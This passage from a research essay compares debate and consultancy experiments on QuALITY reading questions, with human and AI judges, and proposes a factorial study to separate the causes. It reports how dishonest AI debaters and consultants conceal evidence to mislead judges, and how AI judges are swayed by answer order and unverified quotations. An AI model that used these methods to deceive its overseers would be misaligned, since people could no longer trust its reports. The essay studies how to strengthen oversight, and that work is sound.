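| Debaters | Mostly project members | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly competitive debaters | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Judges | Project members, later crowd workers | 194 crowd workers | 16 selected freelancers | The same people as the debaters | 21 trained contractors |
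| Questions | Tricky physics problems | QuALITY, with a tempting wrong option | The same as in the one-round study | QuALITY-HARD, if every careful reader was right | QuALITY-HARD, with stricter checks |
| Baseline | None reported | Passage and snippets | Passage and snippets | One adviser, wrong half of the time | One adviser, wrong half of the time |
| Outcome | No accuracy figures | No gain | No gain | 84% against 74% | 88% against 78% |

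Every row of the table changed between the second 2022 study and the 2023 study. The stories still came from QuALITY, people still argued for assigned answers, and judges still chose between two options. But with so many changes at once, we cannot tell from the 2023 result alone which ones mattered.

Michael and colleagues suggested three reasons why their result differed from the earlier ones: the debates had no fixed length, the judge could ask questions, and the judge could not see the passage. Their participants, questions and baseline were also different.

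Most of these changes applied to both the debates and the consultancies in 2023. In both, judges could ask questions but did not see the passage. The same people took part, and the questions judges had to answer came from the same source. A shared change can explain debate's ten-point lead only if it helped debates more than consultancies.

### Two different comparisons

The 2022 studies tested whether arguments help a judge who already has snippets from both sides, while the 2023 study tested whether two opponents help a judge more than one unreliable adviser does. Neither group ran the other's comparison, so both results can be true.

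Suppose Cora is right 84% of the time whether she sees only Ana's and Ben's quotations or also reads their arguments, and 74% of the time with a single adviser who lies half the time. These debates would then show no gain in the 2022 comparison and a gain of ten percentage points in the 2023 comparison.

The published figures suggest that about half of debate's improvement relative to its baseline came from a lower baseline. In the two-round study, judges' final answers were correct 78% of the time with arguments and 81% without them, under the simple bonuses and excluding abstentions. Debate was therefore three points behind its baseline, and in 2023 it was ten points ahead. This comparison is only a rough guide, because Michael and colleagues warn that accuracy in their study is not comparable with accuracy in the 2022 studies.

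An experiment in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* comes closer to combining the two comparisons. Khan and colleagues hid the story from an AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo, and tested debates in which the debaters could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made the judge less accurate because the arguments helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one.

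This matches the 2022 finding that arguments add nothing to snippets, yet debate also beat consultancy under the same protocol, at least with this judge. Human judges may have relied on quotations too. Of the 16 who answered a survey during Khan and colleagues' trials, 13 said they mostly used the quotations to decide.

Debate may therefore beat consultancy mainly because the judge gets evidence from both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* supports this for AI debaters. Adding a second consultant, who never replied to the first, removed nearly all of debate's lead on easy questions and more than half of it on hard ones.

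Changing how the consultant's answer is chosen can even reverse the result. Kenton and colleagues compared "open" consultancy, in which the AI consultant argues for the answer it prefers, with open debate, in which one debater chooses an answer and an opponent must defend the other. On tasks with a text hidden from the judge, the AI chose correctly 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate overall with the consultant than with the debate.

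But when the AI chose the wrong answer, judges noticed much more often in debates. Someone who wants the most correct answers from a fairly reliable AI system might therefore prefer the consultant. Debate would be more useful to someone training the system, who needs to avoid rewarding its mistakes.

### Longer debates and the threat of a reply

Debates without a fixed length could help because the judge may learn from the extra rounds and because debaters may lie less when the opponent might get another chance to answer. Michael and colleagues argued that the threat of another reply could make arguments more informative and give judges more reason to trust them, but they suggested this as a possible explanation and did not test it separately.

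Some of their debates support the first idea. The judge of the debate about Pashkov, for example, would have chosen the wrong answer after one round. Such cases do not show how much additional rounds help on average, because judges decide when to stop, and they may stop early on easy questions and continue on hard ones.

The extra rounds alone cannot explain why debate outperformed consultancy, since the consultancies were longer and judges could extend them just as freely. The prospect of rebuttal by an opponent is a more plausible explanation, because consultants don't face it.

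However, debate can outperform a single adviser even when the number of rounds is fixed. Khan and colleagues used three rounds and found a lead of ten points. Rahman and colleagues (2025) and Carro and colleagues (2026) later also used three rounds with human judges and found leads of about ten and nine points, though the nine-point lead could be due to chance.

Experiments with AI judges also give little evidence that more rounds help. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds on 400 QuALITY questions. Accuracy was highest after one or two rounds. With more rounds, it fell considerably for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, while GPT-4 Turbo stayed accurate.

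Consultancy became more accurate with extra rounds, because further questioning made dishonest consultants less convincing. Longer sessions could therefore reduce debate's lead.

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, longer debates did not make the final decisions more accurate, but one measure changed as the theory of debate predicts. GPT-4 Turbo rated how persuasive draft arguments were before a debater used them. As the rounds went on, its ratings rose for the honest side's drafts and fell for the dishonest side's.

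Kenton and colleagues tested more kinds of questions, including mathematics and logic, and found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. Letting the second debater answer the first, instead of having both write at the same time, also made no significant difference. They thought extra rounds might become more useful if developers trained models to debate, since the models could learn to use them to attack an opponent's claims. But in the self-play study, judges were as accurate with a model trained for one-turn debates as with one trained for two-turn debates.

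In an early Anthropic experiment, which Bowman described in the 2023 talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, each debater gave one long argument and never replied to the other. Training both the debaters and the judge, all based on Claude 2, still raised judge accuracy from 73% to 78%.

None of this rules out that the threat of a reply helps when the debaters are human. A person embarrassed in front of a judge may avoid the same lie next time. An AI model that only follows written instructions does not learn from one debate to the next, so it may argue in much the same way whether or not a reply will follow.

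### Questions from the judge

Michael and colleagues thought judges' questions made debates more useful, because debaters could clear up confusion and address whatever the judge still doubted. Judges in their silent pilot debates were confused, which fits this explanation.

However, judges' questions should help consultancy at least as much as debate, because a consultancy judge has to ask for missing evidence that a debate judge can rely on the opposing debater to bring up. Michael and colleagues said that letting judges ask questions made consultancy a stronger baseline. The questions may therefore have raised accuracy in the 2023 debates while reducing debate's lead over consultancy.

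The later evidence does not show that asking questions during a debate makes judges more accurate. In Khan and colleagues' trials, human judges were equally accurate whether they took part in the debate or only read the transcript. When one AI model asked the questions and another judged, accuracy was slightly lower than in ordinary debates.

Khan and colleagues' review of the debates that human judges got wrong gives little support to one possible explanation, that AI debaters did not answer questions well. The honest debater had failed to address a judge's question in only 5% of these debates. That figure includes static debates, so the rate was probably higher in debates with live judges, but poor quotations were a much more common problem.

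Because the earlier result had shown no benefit from judge questions, Kenton and colleagues did not test debates that included them, so their study adds no evidence against questions. A direct test with skilled human debaters would be more informative, since they may be better at inferring the judge's doubts from the questions.

### The hidden passage

Judges in the 2022 studies could search the story themselves. Michael and colleagues suggested that the judges might have learned more from skimming it than from the arguments, and so paid the arguments little attention. Hiding the story forces the judge to rely on the debaters.

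Some AI experiments support this. Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4 as both debater and judge on ten sets of questions with no hidden text. On nine of them, debate was less accurate than having one model answer directly or reason step by step. They suggested that a judge with the same knowledge as the debaters can ignore the debate.

The evidence is weaker for the human studies, because workers in the one-round study who said they had read the arguments were no more accurate than those who had ignored them.

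Hiding the passage also gives judges less information, so it is an odd explanation for higher accuracy. In the one-round study, the two sides supplied up to about 1,200 characters of snippets on an average question, and judges also had the whole story for 90 seconds. The 2023 judges saw only about 970 characters of the story in an average debate. They were still right more often, so something other than the hidden passage must have helped them, such as better judges, clearer questions or more time.

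Hiding the passage could still have increased debate's lead by making consultancy harder for judges. A dishonest consultant can conceal a crucial scene only if the judge cannot look it up. Missing evidence of this kind was the most common problem in the consultancies that judges got wrong in 2023, whereas in debates the opponent could supply it.

But debate can also beat consultancy when there is no hidden passage. Kenton and colleagues found this with AI judges on questions about science, mathematics and logic, as did Rahman and colleagues with people judging claims about COVID-19.

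The pilot for the two-round study came close to directly testing whether arguments add anything to snippets when judges cannot read the passage, since its judges first answered without the story. The accuracy of those answers would help show whether they do, but Parrish and colleagues did not publish it.

### More skilled participants

The 2023 participants had more practice at arguing than the 2022 writers, and they received feedback throughout the study. The 2022 arguments were good enough that poor writing is unlikely to explain the earlier null results, but skilled debaters may still make better use of a live exchange.

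The 2023 comparison with GPT-4 suggests that the debaters' skill matters. When GPT-4 replaced people as debater and consultant, debate had no lead over consultancy, even though the baseline and the rules were the same. Michael and colleagues also asked judges to rate, from 1 to 5, how well debaters responded to each other's arguments. People averaged 2.5 and GPT-4 averaged 1.6. For the quality of evidence, people averaged 2.5 and GPT-4 averaged 2.2.

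The choice of baseline alone does not easily explain that result. Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat only if the consultant can lie convincingly. GPT-4 could not do this well in 2023, and neither could the AI consultants in the later coding pilots.

The choice of AI model does not fully explain the change either. In their first trial with people, Khan and colleagues used the same long-context version of GPT-4 as the 2023 study and did not choose the best of several drafts. Debate still beat consultancy, as it did in every trial that compared the two. The instructions to the model, the judges and the fixed number of rounds all differed from 2023, and any of these could explain the different result.

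Khan and colleagues also tested two weaker debaters, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, with human judges. Debate accuracy was lower than in all their trials with GPT-4 models, but dishonest consultants were also less persuasive. The same pattern appeared in 2023 when GPT-4 replaced people.

The 2023 judges were mostly competitive debaters, but Khan and colleagues' contractors reached similar accuracy after five weeks of practice. Good judging therefore does not require competitive debating experience, though it may require training.

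### Different questions

The researchers chose questions differently in 2022 and 2023. Parrish and colleagues required only that each question have a tempting wrong option, so their set included some questions with two defensible answers. They later suspected that such questions were especially difficult for debate.

The 2023 study used only questions for which every careful reader had chosen the official answer. This should remove many arguable questions, but it did not remove all of them. Michael and colleagues drew 59% of their questions from a part of QuALITY where only three careful readers had checked each one. If a reader has an 80% chance of choosing the official answer to an arguable question, all three will choose it about half the time. After the debates, debaters rated the official answer as completely arguable in 10% of cases and as probably or definitely wrong in another 3%.

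Clearer questions should improve accuracy in both consultancies and debates, but the gain may be larger in debates. If an answer is plainly false, an honest opponent can often find a line in the text that disproves it. A judge alone with a dishonest consultant may never see that line.

The 2023 study also tried to drop questions that a single quotation could settle, a change that probably worked against debate. Michael and colleagues called the differences in question selection minor and did not list them among their three reasons.

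Khan and colleagues checked their questions more strictly. They kept a question only if every careful reader found it clear, and they reviewed each question and its pair of answers themselves before showing them to people. This left 200 questions for their human trials. Debate still led by ten points, so the stricter checks made no obvious difference, although the comparison is loose because the study used AI debaters and a fixed number of rounds.

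### How well AI judges stand in for people

Researchers can test many more protocols with AI judges than with people. Kenton and colleagues' study used about five million AI responses. Researchers can use these tests to find settings that might matter, but the results can be misleading about how much those settings affect human judges.

In Khan and colleagues' main comparison, AI judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% with consultancy, a lead of 22 points. With human judges, debate's lead was only ten points, mainly because they were much better at handling a dishonest consultant. Using only AI judges would have made debate's advantage look more than twice as large.

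AI judges also preferred longer arguments and sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified. Their decisions could change when the two answers swapped places, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes reversed its decision this way while being more than 98% confident both times. People, by contrast, tended to be underconfident in debates.

People and AI judges may disagree about which debaters are persuasive. Khan and colleagues' AI judges rated Claude 2.1 about 140 Elo points above GPT-3.5, which implies Claude 2.1 would win about 69% of debates between them. But human judges were almost equally accurate with both models.

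Kenton and colleagues suggested that AI judges might use debates poorly because developers train models to answer questions directly, and judging a debate is an unfamiliar task. Asking the judge to reason step by step did not help and sometimes reduced accuracy, possibly because the judge then paid less attention to the debaters' better reasoning.

In his 2023 talk, Bowman called AI judges "likely a good proxy" for humans during training. That may be true for teaching a model to argue, but tests with AI judges won't necessarily show which debate rules help people most.

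The AI results on rounds and baselines are also old. They date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. Elasky and colleagues' 2026 experiments suggest that extra rounds can still be unnecessary with newer models, because one criticism could account for debate's whole gain. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, still cites experiments from 2023 and 2024 as its evidence that judges do worse with consultancy than with debate.

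### An experiment that could separate the causes

A factorial experiment tests every combination of several changes, so researchers can see what each change does alone and whether its effect depends on the others. The most useful version would vary whether the judge can read the passage, whether evidence comes from two opponents or one adviser, and whether the judge sees arguments as well as quotations.

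These choices give eight conditions. The table shows which ones the New York University studies covered with human debaters and advisers.

| | Two sides, quotations only | Two sides, quotations and arguments | One adviser, quotations only | One adviser, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge can open the passage | 2022 | 2022 | Neither | Neither |
| Judge cannot open the passage | Neither | 2023 | Neither | 2023 |

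The 2022 and 2023 studies have no condition in common. The most important untested condition is one where the judge cannot open the passage and sees only quotations from both sides. Researchers could test this by removing the arguments from finished debates and showing the remaining quotations to new judges. If these judges do as well as those who read the whole debate, the arguments add little, and debate's lead over consultancy comes mostly from having two people search for evidence. If arguments help only when the passage is hidden, then Michael and colleagues were right that hiding it matters.

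A small addition would test whether the threat of a reply makes debaters more honest. The researchers would tell half of the debaters that their opening statement is their only one, and tell the rest that the judge may ask for more rounds. Some judges would see only the openings. If they do better with openings from debaters who knew a reply was possible, the threat itself must have improved the arguments, because these judges saw no replies.

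The effect of letting judges ask questions needs a separate comparison. One judge would question the debaters, a second would read the transcript of that debate, and a third would read a debate held without questions. If the first judge does better than the second, asking one's own questions helps. If the second does better than the third, questions improve the debate even for a judge who did not ask them.

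The researchers should use the same questions in every condition and include some that careful readers disagreed about. They should also assign both experienced judges and crowd workers to every condition. Otherwise, a difference in the questions or the judges could again look like an effect of the rules.

Such an experiment would need about 2,080 judgments. Detecting a ten-point difference between two conditions takes about 260 judgments in each. Testing whether hiding the passage changes the value of arguments by ten points means comparing two differences, which takes about 520 judgments in each of four conditions. Half of those judges would see only quotations from existing debates, and several people could read each transcript, which would save time. Using AI debaters would save more, but the experiment would not show whether the same changes matter when people argue.
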